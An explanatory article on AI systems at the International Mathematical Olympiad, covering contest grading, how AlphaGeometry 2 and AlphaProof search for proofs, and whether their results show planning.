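# Olympiad mathematics as evidence about planning in AI, from AlphaProof to natural-language gold

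## The contest and what would count as planning

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries write proofs for six hard problems. AI developers use the same problems to test mathematical reasoning. In 2024 a pair of systems from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level, in 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold, and in 2026 several systems reportedly earned full marks. Some of these systems search through proof steps that a computer program checks one at a time, while others write a proof in prose. This difference is relevant to whether an AI system has to plan in order to solve hard problems, in mathematics or elsewhere. Planning here means choosing steps by predicting what they lead to and judging the predicted result against a goal.

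### Six problems, 42 points

The contest began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. Each country now sends up to six contestants, all under twenty and not yet at university. According to the IMO's introduction for newcomers, the problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), geometry and number theory, and stay within school mathematics but demand a good deal of invention. Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. They work alone with writing and drawing instruments and may not bring books, calculators or computers.

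The participating countries propose the problems, which should be new and should not have appeared in any other competition. If the problems are new, an AI system cannot simply repeat solutions from its training data, but it may still be able to solve them with a known method.

Each solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven, so the maximum score for the six problems is 42. Seven points require a complete and correct argument, and partial progress earns partial credit. Very few contestants get a perfect score. In 2026, seven out of 666 did, according to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026), which cited the official ranking.

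No fixed score guarantees a medal. After the marking, the Jury, made up mainly of team leaders, sets cutoffs so that about half the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The Jury can award medals to more than half by a two-thirds vote, and in 2024 it awarded 326 medals to 609 contestants, based on adding the figures in the IMO's *Results*. The cutoffs for the three years relevant here come from the same list and, for the latest contest, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

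| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

A score of 29 earned gold in 2024 and 2026 but would have earned silver in 2025. One British contestant took gold in 2026 with four complete solutions and a single point on a fifth problem, while gold in 2025 required the equivalent of five complete solutions. The blogger vEnhance, who marked scripts at the 2024 and 2025 contests, found the first five problems of 2025 surprisingly accessible and counted 45 contestants who scored exactly 35 points (*IMO 2024 and 2025*, 2025). He thinks medal comparisons between people and computers distract more than they help. A medal gives a rank among that year's students, so the list of problems a system solved is more informative than the medal's colour.

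### Who marks the proof

Official marks are decided through a process called coordination. The markers, or coordinators, first try the problem and then write a marking scheme that assigns points to each typical piece of progress. vEnhance recalls that the first draft of the scheme took most of a day for a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid with hidden monsters. The coordinators and each country's leaders read the scripts separately, then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the Jury.

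The marking schemes are confidential, which makes it hard to compare a machine with a student. Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed this problem on the Lean community forum a few weeks before the 2025 contest. Myers thought a proper comparison needs the same schemes, so developers should ask the organisers to let coordinators mark the machine's scripts after the students' scripts.

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces a statement in which Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed Google DeepMind's 2025 score and reported that IMO graders had found the solutions clear. He did not vouch for how the company produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* quotes him as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power used, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced.

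A result called "official" may also not have gone through the full marking process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for marks on the spot, without the marking schemes, team leaders or colleagues that coordination depends on. *IMO 2025* (2025), also by a grader, describes a similar scene at a dinner after the closing ceremony. The coordinator adds that no formal agreement governed AI participation, and that students' scores are published even when they are zero. A company with a bad result could presumably have kept it quiet.

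Former medallists are the best available graders after the contest's own coordinators. In 2024 two of them graded Google DeepMind's solutions on the contest's scale: Timothy Gowers, who also holds the Fields Medal, and Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems. OpenAI relied on former medallists in 2025 (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). They can recognise a proof worth seven points, but they don't take part in the meetings that keep marks consistent across scripts. That matters a lot when a proof has a gap and someone must decide how many points to deduct, though it hardly matters when the proof is clean and complete.

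By 2026 language models were also marking solutions. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, announced that four systems had scored 42 out of 42 in his own test. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the marking. One of the four systems also came from Anthropic. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu says that it sent its solutions to the organisers and, as quoted by GMA Network, claims a perfect score under "the IMO's official judging process". These perfect scores therefore rest on different evidence. Models can miss errors in a persuasive argument. Liu, who works on software for checking proofs, lists a number theory manuscript in which three leading models found no error over twelve rounds of review and a specialised checking agent then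 found one.

### Two ways to produce a proof

One design searches for a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The theorem is stated as a formal goal, and each command, or tactic, changes the current goal, closes it or splits it into subgoals. A small trusted program checks every step mechanically. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which couples a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier mastered chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof explores sequences of steps in Lean until it has proved or disproved a statement, and trains the language model further on every verified proof. For the contest, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Once a proof is finished, a human marker has little to check beyond whether the formal statement matches the original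 problem. Liu sees the model's job in such systems as pruning a search tree within a narrow space fixed in advance.

The other design does not use the formal language. A large language model, a network that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, reads the problem in the same form as the students and writes a proof in prose. Before the final answer it writes a chain of thought, working text in which it can try out cases, make a calculation or drop an idea. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company's 2025 model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools and no internet. No program checks the proof for wrong steps before it is finished. Google DeepMind had noted a year earlier that a system that reasons in natural language has far more data to learn from, but can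 produce plausible steps that are false. It is also harder to tell whether such a system searches, because no separate program keeps a list of the alternatives.

### Policy, value and reward

Two terms from reinforcement learning help compare the designs. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each possible next step a in a position s. In Lean, the position is the set of open goals and the step is a tactic; for a language model, the position is the text so far and the step is the next token. A value, V(s), estimates the expected reward from position s. If a correct proof earns 1 and anything else earns 0, V(s) estimates the chance of finishing the proof from there.

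A search program can favor a different tactic from the one its policy ranks first. Suppose the policy gives three available tactics probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A system that follows the policy alone will usually take the first. A search program can instead apply all three, look at the goals each leaves open, and assign the resulting positions values of, say, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. It may then put its next effort into the third tactic, which the policy ranked last.

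Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earned a higher reward. The system makes many attempts, each attempt earns a reward R, and training adjusts the parameters θ of the network. In a simple version, the adjustment for each step of an attempt is proportional to

(R − b) ∇θ log π(a | s),

where b is a baseline such as the average reward, and the expression after the bracket is the direction in which the parameters must move to make step a more probable. Steps from attempts that did better than average become more frequent, and steps from worse attempts become rarer. The formula has no term for why a step helped. A language model's chain of thought goes through the same mill: if a line like "check the small cases" tends to come before correct proofs, training will produce more such lines.

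### Four tests for planning

The question of planning goes back to an argument over "tool AI", meaning software that would give people answers or advice and let them decide how to act. Early critics of the idea held that solving a hard problem requires searching for actions that bring about an outcome, so even a tool would have to do this if it were capable enough.

As an example of such a search, suppose a traveller must reach a station by nine and can drive along the coast or over the hill. What she does counts as planning if it passes four tests.

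1. She represents alternative steps: both roads are in her mind, including the one that she will not take.
2. She predicts their results. The coast road has roadworks and would get her there at ten past nine, the hill road at ten to.
3. She judges those results against her goal, and only the hill road meets it.
4. Her judgement changes what she does. She turns towards the hill, and with the roadworks on the other road she would have turned towards the coast.

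A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a passenger compares two roads on a map after the driver has already turned onto one, the passenger passes every test but the last. A chain of thought could likewise compare two approaches when the choice between them is already settled. Checking for this requires changing the prediction or the goal while keeping everything else the same, then seeing whether the choice changes accordingly.

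"Outcome-directed" is a broader term than "planning" and covers any system whose behavior depends on whether it reaches a specified result, here a correct proof. A program that writes random proofs until one is accepted is outcome-directed, but it isn't planning because it doesn't predict anything.

Prediction is also unusually easy in mathematics. Lean immediately shows which goals remain after a tactic, so the program only has to predict whether those goals will lead to a proof. A bad tactic wastes only computing time because the program can go back and try another, whereas the traveller can't try both roads and then choose the better trip. Skill at choosing proof steps is therefore weak evidence about planning where actions use a lot of time or resources, can't be undone, or have uncertain effects.

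### Where selection by outcome can happen

Selection by outcome can happen during training, when rewards strengthen some steps and weaken others. This training usually ends before the system is given the problem it has to solve. AlphaProof is an exception because Google DeepMind kept training it during the contest on variations of the contest problems.

Alternatives can also be compared in a harness, the program around a model that samples, checks, selects and revises its outputs. In the "best-of-n" strategy that Scientific American describes, a model generates several solutions, grades them and submits the strongest. This compares finished proofs, without predicting where an unfinished one would lead. A tree search, which follows branching sequences of steps and decides which branch to extend next, comes closer to planning because it has to rate positions where the proof is still incomplete.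 In both cases, the comparison takes place outside the single run of the network that produced the text or the tactic.

Within a single run, the obvious place to look for planning is the chain of thought, where a model may try one approach, reach a contradiction and switch to another. Anyone with access to the chain of thought can read these attempts in order, though it may not record everything that influenced the answer.

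The last place planning could occur is in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the text so far and producing the next token. A network might represent a later line of the proof and choose its current words to lead there. This lookahead would not be visible in the text, so researchers would have to find the representation inside the network, alter it, and check that the output changes.

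Success at one of these places does not carry over to the others. In particular, a system trained on outcomes need not plan when it runs. In noughts and crosses, for example, a programmer can search the whole game once and store the best move for every position. A program that plays from the resulting table will never lose, yet it compares no moves while it plays. Reinforcement learning can similarly leave a network with good responses to familiar kinds of position and no procedure for weighing them. Experience can do the same to a driver. Someone who tried both roads every morning for a year may now take the hill road without thinking, and will arrive on time until the day it closes. A planner who hears of the closure changes her route that same morning, whereas the driver with the habit may not change his until he reaches the barrier.

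The Olympiad sets six new problems a year, and these put some of the same pressure on an AI system. But a new problem may share its structure with thousands of old ones, and a network with a large enough stock of trained responses could solve many of those. We can't tell from a correct proof whether the system planned it or relied on trained responses.

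## AlphaGeometry 2: symbolic deduction with suggested constructions

AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine, which derives facts by fixed rules, with a language model, which suggests additions to the diagram. It provides more evidence than its finished proofs alone because these parts are unusually easy to separate. Researchers can remove the language model, or replace it with something cruder, and count how many problems the program still solves. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version in January 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 was ready for that summer's Olympiad. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) described it in February 2025, and a journal version followed in October.

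### Deduce, construct, deduce again

AlphaGeometry uses its own formal language for geometry instead of Lean. A problem lists the points and the given facts, then a question mark, then the goal. For a triangle with equal sides AB and AC, the part before the question mark is `triangle a b c; a b = a c`. If the goal is to prove that the base angles are equal, the part after it is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

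The engine starts from the given facts and computes their deduction closure, which is every fact its rules can reach. Some rules are geometric and have the form "if these relations hold, so does this one". Others are algebraic. The engine can write the equality of angles ABC and XYZ as

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ),

where s(AB) is the angle between line AB and the horizontal. If BC and YZ are parallel, then s(BC) = s(YZ). Adding the two equations gives s(AB) = s(XY), so AB and XY are parallel as well. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds such consequences across the whole diagram. The engine goes on until no new fact appears.

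Many Olympiad proofs need an auxiliary construction, a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Symbolic deduction alone cannot introduce new objects, and the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a language model. If the engine hasn't derived the goal after making all the deductions it can, the model proposes a construction based on the problem, and the engine runs again on the larger diagram. This repeats until the engine derives the goal or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

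Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with the isosceles triangle above.

1. The engine starts with AB = AC and does not reach the goal.
2. The language model proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has two more facts: BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. They are therefore congruent, and angle ABD equals angle ACD.
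5. Because D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C of the original triangle.

The example shows how a construction can help by splitting the figure, here with D, into two triangles that the engine can compare. An engine with a ready-made rule for isosceles triangles wouldn't need D.

### Training problems from random diagrams

Few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so Trinh and colleagues made their own. They sampled nearly a billion sets of random assumptions and had the engine derive what it could from each. For every derived fact, a traceback algorithm worked backwards through the derivation to find the assumptions the fact depended on. Those assumptions and the fact form a problem, and the steps between them are its solution.

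The same procedure produces examples of auxiliary constructions. Suppose a random diagram contains the isosceles triangle and the midpoint D. The engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal, and traceback finds D in the proof. But the statement needs only A, B and C, so the program moves D from the problem to the solution as a construction step. A language model trained on many such examples learns to supply points missing from a problem's statement.

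This process produced more than 100 million distinct theorems, about 9% of them with auxiliary constructions. The 30 Olympiad problems in the test set were not among these theorems. The model trained first on the whole collection and then on the theorems with auxiliary constructions. For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues used about 300 million theorems from diagrams up to twice as large, half of them with auxiliary constructions. They used no reinforcement learning, so the model learned from constructions in finished proofs and not from its own successes and failures during a search.

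### Several searches at once

The first AlphaGeometry ran a beam search, which extends a fixed number of the language model's top suggestions at each level and drops the rest. AlphaGeometry 2 runs several beam searches in parallel, with language models of different sizes. One search adds a single point at a time, while another can add any number at once. A third spreads the model's suggestions evenly over different types of construction. Some searches are narrow and up to ten levels deep, while others are wide and only four levels deep.

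The searches also share results. An attempt that adds a point and fails to reach the goal may still prove something about the original diagram, for instance that two of its lines are parallel. The program stores these facts in a database that every search can use, and leaves out facts that concern only the added point. When one attempt succeeds, all the searches stop.

The language model in the first version received only the problem. AlphaGeometry 2 adds three lists of facts: those the engine has derived, those it could derive if it assumed the goal, and those that hold numerically in the diagram. Students work out the same kind of facts as the second list when they assume the conclusion on scrap paper to see what follows.

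### From 27 problems to 42

The first version's formal language could express 66% of the Olympiad geometry problems set from 2000 to 2024. The new language covers 88%, with additions for moving points, linear equations between lengths or angles, and questions that ask for a value. It still can't express three-dimensional geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or problems with a variable number of points.

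There were 45 geometry problems in those years, which became 50 because some had to be split for the formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 (84%), compared with 27 (54%) for its predecessor. Chervonyi and colleagues put the average gold medallist's score at 40.9. This comparison is rough because contestants work from ordinary text and their partial marks count as fractions of a problem, as Trinh and colleagues noted about their own version of it.

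The researchers also used these past problems to compare search settings, so problems from outside the set are a better test. The system solved 20 of 30 problems from the Olympiad shortlists that had never appeared in the contest. The rate is lower partly because these were among the hardest shortlist problems that could be formalized.

The ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of the system, show how much depends on trying many constructions:

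- The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems, and a single search tree solved 38.
- On 26 problems that require auxiliary constructions, a language model that always gave its most probable answer, with no tree search, solved two. Taking 32 varied samples instead raised this to nine.
- The best single search kept 128 candidates per level, went four levels deep and took 32 samples from each candidate. This allows up to 4,096 suggestions at one level. Larger beams and more samples solved no further problems.

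The model's first idea was therefore usually wrong or insufficient, and the system succeeded by testing many alternatives. A faster deduction engine made this practical. On 25 problems that deduction alone could not solve, the new engine finished its derivations in 3.4 seconds on average, compared with almost 20 minutes for the old one.

Changes to the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model trained on English versions of the proofs did as well as one trained on the formal language, and a model that also received a picture of the diagram did no better when used on its own. After only 250 training steps, one model paired with the symbolic engine solved 27 problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry.

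### Problem 4 in 2024

Problem 4 of the 2024 Olympiad concerns a triangle ABC whose inscribed circle has centre I. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB, and P is the point other than A where line AI meets the circle through A, B and C. X and Y are points on line BC chosen so that certain lines through them touch the inscribed circle. Contestants had to prove that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

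The midpoints have no simple relation to I, so contestants would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on line BI such that angle AEB is a right angle. Since L is the midpoint of the hypotenuse AB, it is equally far from A, B and E. The new point also creates pairs of similar triangles, among them ABE with YBI and ALE with IPC. The engine could derive the remaining angles and ratios from these.

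Google DeepMind reported a time of 19 seconds, counted from when the program received the formal version of the problem. This excludes the time people spent translating the problem by hand. Myers gave the proof all seven points, a quarter of the 28 that AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof earned together.

Translation has since become partly automatic. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, translate each problem five times and then combine the attempts. This worked for 33 of 44 past problems. They report that the system solved the 2025 Olympiad's geometry problem from its ordinary wording in 20 seconds.

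### Where the goal enters

The engine uses the goal only to determine when it can stop, not to choose its deductions. In the isosceles triangle, once D is in place, it can derive that the base angles are equal and that AD is perpendicular to BC. It would derive both facts whichever one it had to prove.

The language model reads the goal as part of its input, so a different goal can lead it to suggest different points. The probability it assigns to a construction serves as a rough estimate of usefulness, learned from proofs of similar statements. These probabilities form a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, even though the model learned them from examples. Chervonyi and colleagues describe no separate value network to estimate how close a failed attempt came to a proof. TongGeometry, a system from another group, has one. According to figures that Chervonyi and colleagues collected,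 it solved 28 of the 30 problems in the older test set without its value estimates and all 30 with them.

The loop as a whole is directed at an outcome, because a construction succeeds only if the goal follows from it, and it also compares alternatives. But it does very little of the predicting that planning requires. The program adds a point, derives the consequences and checks whether the goal is among them, rather than forecasting where a construction will lead before choosing it.

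### The engine without the language model

If deduction and testing contribute most to solving the problems, methods that use less compute to suggest constructions should also do well. Several groups have tested this on the 30 problems that Trinh and colleagues used.

| Method | Source of constructions | Solved of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engine alone | none | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
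| First engine with human-designed rules | fixed templates | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| First engine with Wu's method | none | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | language model | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Faster engine with random points | chance | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | patterns in the diagram | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | several language models | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

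Wu's method, from the 1970s, translates a diagram into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the goal follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved ten problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) and solved 15, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed. Combined with the first engine, it solved 21 on a laptop with five minutes per problem. *Newclid* (2024), a rebuilt version of the engine, solved one of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve.

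In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) went further and replaced the language model with random selection. Their engine solved 15 problems alone and 25 when a program added random points and reran it. They then built HAGeo, which calculates the coordinates of the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on an existing circle. It adds up to six of these points at random and runs the engine, making as many as 4,096 attempts per problem. HAGeo solved 28 problems, even though its rules for selecting points don't use the statement to be proved. It also solved the 2024 and 2025 Olympiad geometry problems in under 20 seconds each.

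Duan and colleagues also found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 from 2020, in which one step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They therefore count 24 solved problems for AlphaGeometry instead of 25. They suspect a programming mistake, and a bug in the program that checks proofs can let an invalid one pass.

The language model may have contributed even though random points tied with AlphaGeometry, because random points had a better engine. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times as fast as the first AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point, which the older engine could not. A fair test of the language model would give it the same engine. Duan and colleagues also compared the methods on 409 Olympiad-level problems. AlphaGeometry solved 43.3%, random points 49.9% and HAGeo 64.3%, but AlphaGeometry had a much smaller beam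 than in its original tests, to fit the time limit on one machine.

Still, many Olympiad geometry problems evidently don't require much foresight about which point to add, since random choice plus exhaustive deduction matched a system that had reached roughly silver-medal level. The hardest problems appear to require more. Of the 65 that users of a mathematics platform rated most difficult, adding random points solved two with 2,048 attempts per problem and three with 8,192, while HAGeo's more selective choices solved six and nine, respectively.

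## AlphaProof: tree search over formal proofs

AlphaGeometry can rely mostly on its deduction engine because fixed rules derive only a limited number of facts from a diagram. Algebra and number theory have no such limit. From a = b alone, one can derive a + 1 = b + 1, a + 2 = b + 2 and so on, so a prover has to choose its steps. AlphaProof chooses them with a neural network, which proposes tactics and estimates how much work remains after each one, and a tree search, which allocates the computing time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the method in November 2025, more than a year after the contest.

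### What Lean computes and what it leaves open

A position in AlphaProof's search consists of open goals in Lean, each with the facts available for proving it. When AlphaProof tries a tactic, Lean either rejects it with an error or returns exactly the goals that remain, so AlphaProof doesn't need a learned model to predict what its steps do.

Lean does not check whether those goals can be proved. Suppose the goal is a + b ≤ c + d, and a tactic replaces it with two goals, a ≤ c and b ≤ d. Lean accepts the step because the two new inequalities together imply the original. But if a = 3, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 5, the original goal is true (4 ≤ 7) and the first new goal is false (3 ≤ 2). Later tactics on this branch may all be legal, but they cannot finish the proof. The network's value estimate is meant to identify such positions early.

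A single tactic can also do a great deal. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad gives four numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1.

The AlphaProof solution that Hubert and colleagues print has only two main steps. It first applies a library theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, with a, b, c and d serving both as the numbers and as their weights. This gives

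aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

The remaining step is to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1. A person would write 1 as (a + b + c + d)³, expand both sides and compare them term by term. AlphaProof instead gives a few expressions as starting points to `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that proves the goal. The tree for this proof is very shallow, but the last step contains another search, which people programmed into Lean.

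The proof also opens the way human solutions to the problem usually do. The problem had been public for years and AlphaProof's network had been trained on mathematical text, so the opening isn't strong evidence of invention.

### Eighty million statements

AlphaProof needs formal problems to practise on, and people have written few of them. Google DeepMind started with about one million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of Gemini to translate them into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the article.

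Many of these translations were bound to be wrong. For example, a translator might drop the condition that a number is positive and turn a true theorem into a false statement. But the Ars Technica article *DeepMind's latest* (2025) explains that a mistranslated problem is still useful for training, because the system can try to prove or disprove the Lean statement as written. Accuracy matters much more at the contest, where a proof of the wrong statement earns no points.

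The network that works on these statements has three billion parameters. One part reads the position, and another writes six candidate tactics at a time. The network also estimates the value of the position, as probabilities spread over 64 bins. Its training had three stages:

1. It trained on 300 billion tokens of text. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes this text as mathematics and code.
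2. It learned to imitate people on 300,000 pairs of a position and a tactic from Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics.
3. It learned by reinforcement from its own proofs, over a million training steps. The store of examples for this stage held up to 60 million pairs, 200 times as many as the human set. Human examples still made up 10% of the training data.

During reinforcement learning, a program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker selects which statements AlphaProof attempts and how many simulations each attempt gets. Half of the attempts are to disprove the statement. Each simulation follows the search tree down from the original statement and extends it. A first attempt gets 250 simulations, and the limit grows by 17% after every failure, up to 16,000. It is about 1,200 after ten failures and reaches the maximum after 27. AlphaProof therefore runs long searches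 on a statement only after shorter ones have failed.

The matchmaker also gives more weight to statements from which the network can still learn. Statements classed as "interesting", presumably those that AlphaProof proves on some attempts but not others, have a weight of 1. Undecided statements have a weight of 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001, and disproved ones 0. As the network learns from its verified proofs, later searches can prove harder statements.

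### An induction proof as a tree

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For instance, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A proof in Lean can go like this:

```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ]
    rw [ih]
    ring
```

The tactic `induction` replaces the claim with two subgoals. The base case is that a sum of no numbers equals 0². The induction step is to prove the claim for n + 1 from the assumption, named `ih`, that it holds for n.

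The tree therefore branches in two ways. When the network proposes several tactics for one goal, only one has to succeed, so if `induction` fails, another tactic may still work. When one tactic creates several subgoals, AlphaProof has to prove all of them. A program that treated these subgoals as alternatives might count a theorem as proved after proving only the base case of an induction.

*DeepMind's latest* reports that AlphaProof pays a penalty for each step, so the value of a position reflects how many steps it still needs. Suppose the network estimates two more steps for the base case and seven for the induction step. As *AlphaProof Paper* describes it, the program passes the value of the hardest subproof up the tree. The estimate for opening with `induction` is then

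1 + max(2, 7) = 8,

where the 1 stands for the induction tactic itself. Finding a shorter proof of the base case would not change this number. The induction step alone determines it, and if that subgoal turns out to be unprovable, any work on the base case was wasted. So the search turns to the induction step first.

There the program tries `rw [Finset.sum_range_succ]`, which separates the last term from the sum. Lean returns the new goal of proving that the sum of the first n odd numbers, plus 2n + 1, equals (n + 1)². Suppose the network now estimates that two more steps are needed. The estimate for the induction step is then 1 + 2 = 3, and the estimate for opening with induction falls to 1 + max(2, 3) = 4. Induction would now rank ahead of another opening estimated at six steps, which had looked better before this update.

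Two more tactics finish the induction step. The first uses the assumption to replace the sum with n², and the second, `ring`, checks that n² + 2n + 1 equals (n + 1)². `simp` then proves the base case, which is the only goal left. The estimates in this example are invented. AlphaProof averages over many visits to each position, so its estimates would change more gradually.

To choose among tactics, AlphaZero uses a rule that also takes into account how often the search has already tried each one. It selects the step a with the largest

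Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average value found after taking that step, and P is the probability the policy assigns to it. N(s, a) counts the visits to the step, N(s) counts the visits to all steps from the position, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made nine visits. One tactic has a probability of 0.6, eight visits and an average value of 0.2, so its score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.4. Another has a probability of 0.3, one visit and an average value of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.55. The search tries the second tactic next, even though the first has a higher probability and average value. If further visits to the second find low values, its score will drop and the search will return to the first.

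AlphaProof's published settings include the same components, plus separate ones for positions where a tactic has created several subgoals. They also let the program request more tactics at positions it visits often, which helps because the first six suggestions may all be useless.

Because the rule for subgoals counts only the longest case, a tactic that splits a goal into 40 cases of three steps each gets an estimate of 1 + 3 = 4. It ranks above a tactic that leaves a single goal needing seven steps, although the 40 cases require 120 tactics in total and a person writing the proof by hand would prefer the single goal.

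AlphaZero has a simpler choice of moves than AlphaProof. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Theorem Proving*, a set of notes from Stanford, gives AlphaZero's encoding of chess moves as 8 × 8 × 73, or 4,672 possibilities, whereas a Lean tactic is a piece of text with no fixed list behind it. AlphaZero's network learns to predict a win, draw or loss and to imitate the move preferences that its search arrived at. AlphaProof's network learns how much of a proof remains and which tactics occurred in successful proofs. A proof has no opponent, but when a tactic creates several subgoals, the most difficult one decides the outcome, much as the opponent's strongest reply does in chess. AlphaZero can produce endless practice by playing against itself, while AlphaProof depends on a supply of problems at a suitable level.

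It is less certain whether the tree search is essential. In a Lean community forum discussion opened by AlphaProof team member Eric Wieser (Wieser, 2024, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*), a participant quoted Stanislas Polu, who had tried to get better results from this kind of search but was never convinced that it beat the simpler method of sampling many proofs directly, keeping the correct ones and retraining the network on them. Jason Rute, who also works on machine learning for theorem proving, replied that tree search is used for both search and training, and that in earlier work it had learned much faster than the simpler method. A fair comparison would give both methods the same network, problems and amount of computation.

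### Practising on variants of one problem

A longer search helps only if the network sometimes proposes the tactics that the proof needs. If the key idea has a negligible probability, AlphaProof can examine thousands of positions without trying it. For the hardest problems, the system therefore trains the network further through test-time reinforcement learning. It generates variants of the problem (millions, according to Hubert and colleagues), tries to prove or disprove them, trains on the proofs it finds, and returns to the original problem with the updated network.

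Problem 2 of the 2024 Olympiad shows how an easier variant could help. It asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. One could start with b = 1, so that the second number is always a + 1. (This is an illustration, not a variant that Google DeepMind has published.)

- If n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1.
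- If n is even, aⁿ + 1 is 2 more than a multiple of a + 1, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2.
- The two can agree only if a + 1 is at most 2, which means a = 1.

The useful idea is to compare two kinds of exponent. A network that has just proved several statements this way will be more likely to propose the same comparison in the full problem, where the right exponents are harder to spot.

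The settings are more aggressive than in the main training. Searches start at 125 simulations, and the limit doubles after each failure, reaching 16,000 after seven. A quarter of the training data comes from Mathlib and the network's earlier proofs, presumably so that it doesn't lose its general skills as it specialises. The resulting network is adapted to one problem, so the process has to start again for the next.

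Learning from a failed attempt in this way takes a lot of compute. But success on one variant changes the network's suggestions at every position in the next search, which can't happen if the tree is made larger and the network stays the same.

### What more computing buys

The article's supplementary file gives solve rates on past non-geometry Olympiad problems that had already been translated into Lean. Compute is measured in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for one day, so 500 TPU-days could mean 500 chips running for a day.

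| Computing per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | tree search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | tree search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | with test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | with test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The computing budget grows by a factor of 360,000 from the first row to the last. Number theory gains the most, and more than half of its gain comes from the longer tree search alone. Most of the gain in algebra comes after test-time training starts. Combinatorics rises by only nine percentage points, and four out of five combinatorics problems remain unsolved at the highest budget.

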